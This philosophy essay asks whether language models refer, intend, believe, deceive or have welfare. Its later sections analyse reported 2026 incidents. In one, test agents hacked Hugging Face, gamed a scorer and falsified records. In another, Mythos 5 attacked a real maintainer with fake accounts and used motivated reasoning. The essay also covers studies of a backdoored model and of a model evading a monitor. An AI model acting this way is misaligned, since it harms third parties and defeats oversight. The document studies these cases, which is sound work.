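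Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to a similar proposal by citing Saul Kripke, who held that people inherit a name's reference only if they intend to use it as others do. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, I am no longer talking about the emperor. This shows that an intention can break the link with earlier uses, but not that keeping the link always requires an intention. A speaker who never thinks of renaming anything may keep it by default.

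Meaning might also come from the people who build a model. Samuel Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, describes sharing a first name and an email account with his son. When their bank sends an automatic message to "Samuel", nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but the name still refers to one of them because people designed the system to work that way. Likewise, a thermostat can display the temperature truthfully without intending anything. Wheeler thinks ChatGPT's statements can be true or false because its designers intended it to produce true and relevant sentences.

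If Grindrod or Wheeler is right, the reply about lilies means that lilies are poisonous to cats, and it is true. That doesn't settle whether the model meant to warn anyone, because a thing can carry a warning without intending anything, as a label on a bottle does.

### Names for new things

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) look for something a model could do with words only if it had intentions. They first make the best case for the opposing view, which they call bibliotechnism. It holds that a language model is a tool for passing on what people have written, like a library or a photocopier. A photocopied sentence about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the original did, even if the page fell into the machine by accident.

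Language models also write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these could inherit their meaning too. They imagine a program that takes a sentence and swaps any name in it for another. Given a sentence about Shakespeare's birth, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false and probably new, but it is meaningful because its words and structure come from meaningful text. A language model is more complicated, but its new sentences can also inherit their meaning if it produces intelligible text because it was trained on intelligible text.

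Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model responds to the statistics of text and not to its intelligibility. If people had written text with the same statistics but completely different meanings, training would have produced the same model. The objection seems too strong, because it would also apply to photocopies, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept have meaning. A photocopier responds only to ink and would copy the same marks whatever they meant.

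Names that a model invents are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet in favour of the third estate, served on the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. The name presumably doesn't refer to him anywhere in the training text, so it can't have inherited its reference from there. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

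Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might give such a name its reference:

| Whose intentions | Lederman and Mahowald's reply |
|---|---|
| The people who gave feedback in training | A model without this training could probably do the task too |
| The model's creators | Another team could build the same model for a different purpose, and its text would seem just as meaningful |
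| The user who wrote the prompt | The model would write the same text if a random process happened to produce the prompt |
| The reader | Readers could also understand words that the wind wrote in sand, which mean nothing |

They think the last of the four options is the most promising, but they prefer the simpler explanation that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. This explanation would also predict how the model answers further questions about Marion. If interpretationism is true, the success of such explanations is evidence that models have intentions, so anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become somewhat more confident that models have them.

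The conclusion is modest, but the example supports it less well than it seems to. The famous pamphlet on the third estate was by the Abbé Sieyès, who survived the Revolution by decades. Other members of the Committee of Public Safety, such as Saint-Just, died along with Robespierre. GPT-4 may have chosen Robespierre first and made a mistake about the pamphlet, or it may have written one plausible clue after another about the French Revolution without choosing anyone. In the Twenty Questions experiments, models had trouble keeping to a target that they hadn't written down. The picture is a better example because it stays in the context and later answers can depend on it. However, Lederman and Mahowald only assume that models can do these tasks reliably, and leave it to others to test this.

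### A speaker that changes with the prompt

Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that language models represent the world much stronger than the evidence that they act on stable desires. They take five conditions for representation from different theories and argue that language models meet all of them: a model's internal states carry information, affect what it writes, support reasoning, can mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection. In the Othello experiment, a network trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves did equally well in games that began with the fourth, so it hadn't just memorised positions.

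For action, Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments with bargaining games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had already played the other role. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can adjust their behaviour to other agents, but they don't consider it decisive.

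They see instability as the most serious threat, a point they credit to Murray Shanahan and others, who noted that a small change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently. It is hard to say that a system uses various means to reach one goal if the goal seems to change with the prompt's wording.

One of their replies is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which leads it to do different things for different users. This could be true, but it is easy to make "pleasing the user" fit whatever a model writes, as with the lectern that wanted to stay in Oxford. The explanation would need to predict something in advance, for example that a model will praise a bad poem when the user says she wrote it and criticise the same poem when she says a rival did.

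Their other reply is that each session produces a separate agent. If I ask a model for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, the agent on Tuesday wants to beat me at chess and has no interest in poetry. The instability would then be a difference between agents, not a fault in any of them. But we would then have to say what these agents are.

### Model, instance, character or conversation

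When people ask what ChatGPT intends, they may be thinking of the trained model. Much of what a chatbot seems to know belongs to the model. The fact about Balzac's wedding, for example, is available in every conversation because it is stored in the weights. But specific intentions are hard to attribute to the model, because it may be helping one person argue for a new runway while helping another argue against it. If the model had both intentions, the two would conflict, even though each conversation is coherent. Frankish adds that a model in the abstract doesn't cause anything. He assumes that the player of the chat game is a physical copy of the model running on a server, but mentions that the short-lived activity in one chat session might be a better candidate.

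A communicative intention is also directed at a particular hearer. The information about the woman with the cat is in the text of her conversation, not in the trained model's weights. So if anything meant to warn her about lilies, an instance, which is the model together with that text, is a much better candidate than the model alone.

Strictly speaking, each new token changes the context and so produces a new instance. An intention to explain something over three paragraphs would have to last through hundreds of instances. In "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models," Chalmers discusses a longer-lasting candidate, the thread, which is the series of instances linked by a conversation. Threads also avoid a problem with Frankish's physical copies, which is that one server can handle many conversations and different servers can handle parts of the same one. But threads can divide. If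 a user goes back and asks for a different reply, two conversations continue from the same beginning, and both inherit any intentions from before the split.

The speaker might instead be the character that the text portrays. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a part that its training and prompt set up. An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't intend to kill the king, although Macbeth does. Similarly, within the story, a helpful assistant might intend to warn the user, while the system that produces the text has no such intention. This fits Frankish's account rather well, since the player of the chat game also seems to advise people without actually advising them.

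The comparison between language models and actors has two limits. First, we know what actors are like offstage, but when a language model stops playing one character, what it writes next may just be the words of another, such as the default assistant. Second, a character played by a model can do real damage, while Macbeth can't hurt anyone in the audience. If a model plays a character who deletes a database, and the software carries out the command, the data are gone. Saying that only the character intended this doesn't help us predict or prevent it.

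Researchers may be able to look for characters inside the network. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) connect the question of how to count minds in language models with persona vectors, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits such as a tendency to flatter. Smolin and Wilder cite their paper, as well as Chalmers and Goldstein and Lederman, when discussing where to locate beliefs. One option they mention is the model while it has a certain persona, which lies between the model and the instance. Such an agent could appear in many conversations at once, and another could replace it halfway through one of them.

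### How much belongs to the instance

Smolin and Wilder measured part of the difference between a model and its instances. They used two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, with 30 cases from each of their three areas. For each case, a model first reasoned in writing, for example about how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf, without having to settle on a number. The researchers collected five pieces of reasoning per case, then continued each one several times independently, asking for a probability each time. The continuations of one piece of reasoning make up a branch.

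If the belief belonged entirely to the trained model, it shouldn't matter which branch an answer came from. To see how much it mattered, the researchers calculated what share of the variation in answers to the same case came from differences between branches:

share = variance between branches / (variance between branches + variance within branches).

Suppose the branches' typical answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and so do the answers within each branch. The share is then 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5. Smolin and Wilder found shares of around 0.5, so about half of the variation came from the reasoning that the answers in a branch had in common.

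The calculation leaves out what all the answers to a case have in common, so the result doesn't mean that half of a belief belongs to the instance. If a model always put a patient's chance between 24% and 26%, the branches could account for half of that variation and still hardly affect the estimate.

The researchers asked all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning and used some of the answers to predict the others. Answers from one branch usually predicted those from another fairly well, so instances of the same model tend to have similar beliefs. Predictions within a branch were better, sometimes much better. Knowing which model a chatbot is therefore helps to predict what it will do next, but reading what it has already written in that conversation helps more.

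The experiment concerned beliefs, and it didn't vary the character the model was playing. But researchers could use the same method to study intentions. They could stop the story of Marion Starlight after the first clue, have the model continue it many times, and ask in each continuation who Marion is. If the answer was Robespierre in nearly all the continuations, that would be evidence that the model had chosen him before it wrote the rest of the clues. If the answers included a dozen different people, whom the name referred to would not have been settled by the first clue, and an intention to refer to Robespierre could belong at most to the conversations that went on to name him.

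## What a successful attribution permits us to conclude

Suppose programmers can usually predict what a coding agent will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it, such as the belief that a file is missing or the desire for the tests to pass. Their success doesn't establish that the agent lied about a test or that it deserves some consideration, even if interpretationists are right that it really has those beliefs and desires. A cat may believe that a bird is in the hedge and want to catch it, but that isn't enough to make the cat blameworthy for killing it.

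The table lists six conclusions and what each one needs besides predictive success.

| Conclusion | Further premise |
|---|---|
| Engineers may say that the system believes and wants things | Talking this way saves effort and doesn't mislead the people who hear it |
| It will act as predicted in a new kind of situation | The same beliefs and desires guide it there |
| It lied | It believed that what it wrote was false and was trying to make someone believe it |
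| Its account of its reasons is correct | The account depends on whatever produced the behaviour |
| It is to blame | It could tell that the act was wrong and could have held back for that reason |
| It has interests | Getting what it wants can be good for it |

### Where the words help and where they mislead

We can't observe other people's understanding or intentions either. We attribute them because this lets us predict what people will do without considering how their brains work. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, recommend the same attitude to machines. They ask when a model's behavior and role in society make it reasonable to attribute understanding to it, rather than whether it "really" understands.

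Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, are more worried about the risks. They sort 21 concerns about treating AI systems as human into five groups: people's knowledge, their feelings, their agency, moral and other norms, and institutions. They accept "as-if" talk of goals or memory where a system's abilities support it, but they want separate evidence for each stronger claim, such as the claim that the system understands or is conscious.

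Freire and colleagues also point out that better performance can make the mistake of reading a mind into fluent text more tempting. They compare it to seeing a face in a cloud, and think it can happen even to people who know they are using a program. Grammar may contribute, since "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" makes ChatGPT the subject of "says", where we expect a speaker.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because both judge the words partly by their effects. A programmer who says the agent has the wrong file in mind may fix the problem a minute later, while a patient who says a chatbot understands her illness may stop checking what it tells her. The first remark could pass Van Dijk and colleagues' own test and the second fail it.

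Programmers can also predict a behaviour better without words like "want" when they know how training produced it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. If the model wanted to deceive Alice, it would tell her the truth once she announced that she would disbelieve everything it said. Anyone who knows about the training would still expect a wrong answer. The paper suggests that the model is probably just carrying out a trained response, and if so, the design stance predicts its behaviour better.

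In another example, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have been planning to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Someone who knows what the training rewarded can predict the harsher wording without knowing which is true, and knows what to change to stop it.

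### Why the agents broke in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

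The most direct evidence is what the agents wrote while reasoning. METR had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model found interest in the scorer in 97 of them and interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, so most agents showed both. It identified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and the solutions or records for about 30%.

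These numbers are fairly weak evidence. METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, and its investigators believed the two motives were often hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol did the reading, and it also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

The agents' actions are better evidence. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks without doing the task. But they didn't consider the answer enough, because they mistakenly thought the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. An agent that only wanted the answer would have looked at it, but some agents even warned newcomers not to look at the answer to their own task, since having seen it might count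 against them.

The agents could still have wanted other agents' worked solutions, which might have shown them a legitimate way to reach the answer. But many had little reason to steal a solution, because they were already very confident that their tasks were impossible. They may well have been right, since the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be solved in the intended way.

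If METR is right about the motive, we can predict how the agents would have behaved in other circumstances. If they had learned that the scorer checked only the answer, we would expect them to have submitted it and lost interest in Hugging Face. If they had learned that Hugging Face held nothing about the scorer, we would expect most of them to have left, even if it held plenty of solutions. If they were after solutions instead, learning that it held nothing about the scorer should have made little difference.

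Nobody has tested these predictions on the agents. About 95% of the agents were instances of one model, which METR couldn't run because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. METR therefore attributed the motive after the event, when it is easier to find one that fits. The motive is also vaguer than it sounds, because agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something interesting to share.

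A desire to pass the test doesn't explain everything the agents did, either. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, to get information for the others. One agent wrote that it would never see the result but that the experiment would be altruistic. We could attribute to these agents a desire to help their peers. But one researcher noted that they had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and the habit may have carried over. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose.

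The agents' cooperation can be explained both by their training and by a desire to help, since training may be how they came to have that desire. We could still try to test whether "it wants to help" adds anything to the explanation from training. An agent that wants to help should refuse another agent's request if it can see that granting the request would harm the group, while an agent with only a trained habit of cooperating might grant it anyway.

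### A judgement that didn't match the conduct

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month, and it could still run the model involved. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

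In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this did no real-world harm.

During the test, the model called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in an exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in early August the institute's researchers didn't yet know how far the model believed it was in a fictional scenario. If it attacked because it believed this, we should expect it to stop once it has good evidence that the maintainer is a real person.

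An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of the work so far with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the attack and added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some runs they let the model continue its task with simulated tools, so that it couldn't affect anyone. In others they asked it about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

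With about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with 16, it went on with the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The question itself may have produced a judgement that the model never made while it was working, although one could also say that the model believed the maintainer was real and didn't care. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. A driver who is late for an appointment may know that the road passes a school, and would say so if asked, without thinking of it as he speeds up. We would still say that he knows about the school, but we couldn't use this knowledge to predict how fast he will drive.

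Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence supports a third explanation, which they call motivated reasoning, in which the model reached whatever conclusion made its approach to the task seem acceptable. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file is no evidence either way.

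If the model had only been careless, we might expect some of its bad arguments to favour the conclusion that the maintainer is real. But it could lean towards "simulated" because most of the people in its training were simulated, and it would then make the same mistakes without any motive. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the model a task it can finish only if the maintainer is real. A model that reasons towards whatever suits its task should then give bad arguments for a real maintainer, while a model with a habit from training should not.

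The researchers also suggest that the model's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. This design-stance explanation predicts similar gaps in long tasks that don't involve hacking. They couldn't check it without detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models clearly showed this mismatch between answer and action. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but the researchers think this may be partly because it wrote more often that someone might be testing its alignment. Its restraint is therefore weaker evidence about what it would do when it doesn't suspect a test.

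These results limit how far we can extend a successful attribution. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, a strong model's stated probability predicted its decisions well, but each decision was a single step. Mythos 5's stated judgement did not predict what it did midway through a long task. Van Dijk and colleagues give a related warning about psychological tests. In one, a child sees that a sweet box contains a pencil and must say what a friend who hasn't looked inside would expect to find. We have a fair idea of what a child needs in order to pass but know much less about how a language model does it, so we have less reason to expect the model to keep track of people's beliefs in other situations.

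### Lies and honest accounts

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* borrows a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by how it looks. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but by instinct. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden, though perhaps it has only learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe, so she will bluff differently against someone who has seen through her bluffs.

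Only the poker player clearly has the intention we usually mean when we call someone a liar. We can test whether the dog has it too by watching what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining just the same, it has probably only learned a habit. We can test language models in a similar way by changing what the listener seems to know.

The fake accounts Mythos 5 created look like the poker player's kind of deception, since they could work only by giving the maintainer a false impression. But if the model thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, it may not have been trying to make any real person believe anything. We can't decide whether it meant to deceive someone until we know what it believed, and its answers and its conduct support different conclusions about that.

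The agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted to mislead a scorer. They put a lot of effort into making their cheating look legitimate, and some falsified parts of their own records in small trials. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They imagined the scorer as a model that would read their records, but it didn't exist. They could still have intended to deceive it, just as a burglar can wear a disguise for a camera that isn't there. But that intention doesn't show that they were lying to their developers.

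An honest account of one's reasons can also be wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added two numbers, it described a method it hadn't used, though it may not have meant to mislead anyone. An account is trustworthy only if it depends on the process it describes.

The written reasoning in the Hugging Face case deserves some trust. The agents were very interested in altering the record of their actions but didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning, and they wrote openly about cheating. The reasoning of Mythos 5 is less reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate, earlier incident, in which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's actions because the model's invalid reasoning would have justified them. Someone who reads such reasoning to check whether a model is planning harm may be wrongly reassured, even if the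 model was not trying to hide anything.

### Whether to blame the machine

We usually excuse people who couldn't have known they were doing wrong or couldn't have stopped themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't obviously have the first excuse. METR found that they often wrote that their behaviour was unintended, and many acknowledged that the attack was clearly outside their task. A few also held back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided the most destructive actions for ethical reasons but continued with the rest of the attack.

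Even so, an agent that writes "this is unethical" may not be capable of being moved by that thought. In the experiments with Mythos 5, learning that a real person would suffer didn't stop the attack, but an explicit instruction usually did. A person who behaved this way would seem to follow orders without understanding the reasons for them. Some philosophers would blame such a person more, while others would doubt that blame made sense.

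It is also unclear what we would be blaming. If the intention belonged to one instance, that instance no longer exists once its run ends, and retraining the model changes other instances that did nothing. Retraining may still be a good idea, but it needs no more justification than repairing a machine does.

The people who run a model remain responsible for what they let it do, whether or not the model is to blame. Showing that the model had intentions doesn't excuse them for leaving it able to cause harm. The institute holds that a test environment has to prevent harm even if the model doesn't behave as expected.

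### From desires to welfare

If a machine has interests, people can also wrong it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some language agents may already have wellbeing, so things can go well or badly for them. Their example is the agent that planned a Valentine's Day party in the simulated town. They think it wanted the party, according to most theories of desire. Someone's life goes better when they get what they want, according to one leading theory of wellbeing. If these theories are right, a successful party was good for the agent, and cancelling it would have been bad.

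Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider theories on which wellbeing consists of pleasure, or of a list of goods worth having whether or not anyone wants them. But the argument from desire most directly uses the kind of evidence we have been discussing, since it starts from a desire that helps predict what the agent does.

A critic could deny that the agent has desires. On the hedonic theory, to want a party is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems there will be one, so something without feelings can't have desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we can conceive of someone who wants to do the right thing but acts purely from duty and takes no pleasure in it. Most theories of desire also allow for desires that don't involve any feeling.

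The more important disagreement is about whether anything can be good or bad for a being that isn't conscious. Here, a being counts as conscious if it has experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. Psychologists who study how people attribute minds often separate agency, which includes planning and self-control, from experience, which includes pain and pleasure. Freire and colleagues stress that crediting a system with agency doesn't imply that it has experiences, welfare or any moral claim on us.

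Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also separate desire from consciousness. This lets them conclude that an agent has desires without first showing that it is conscious, but it also means that the desires are no evidence that the agent feels anything. They therefore need the premise that a being can have wellbeing without consciousness, and many critics will reject it.

A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit gives the premise some support. You meet a seriously ill stranger on a train and come to want her to recover. She does recover, but you never hear about it. If getting what you want is good for you even when you never find out, the benefit isn't a feeling. But Parfit thought it implausible that her recovery makes your life go better. Even someone who disagrees with him could insist that only beings with some experiences can benefit from anything.

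Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini grant that growing is in some sense good for a plant, but they don't think plants have wellbeing. They therefore need to explain why a party is good for an agent in a way that growth isn't good for a plant. They can answer that the agent has a mental life and the plant doesn't. A critic will reply that a mental life matters in this way only if there is something it is like to live it.

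Another difficulty is that developers can easily change what these agents desire. The party planner's goal was a sentence in a file, and a developer could have replaced it with a desire for the sun to rise tomorrow. On the simplest version of the theory, this edit would have made the agent's life go very well. Defenders of the theory could count only desires that the agent would keep on reflection, or that fit with its other goals. They need a restriction like this for people too, since we don't think someone is well off just because others have taught him to want very little.

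Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, even without proof that language agents have wellbeing, our uncertainty is enough to require a dramatic change in how we treat them. Freire and colleagues' concerns weigh against this, because talk of a machine's interests may encourage people to see it as more human than it is. Better predictions won't resolve the disagreement, because someone who wrongly thinks that an agent was better off for having its party will never get a prediction wrong as a result. Mistakes about an agent's beliefs are easier to detect. For example, a programmer who wrongly thinks that an agent believes a file is missing will find out when restoring the file makes no difference.
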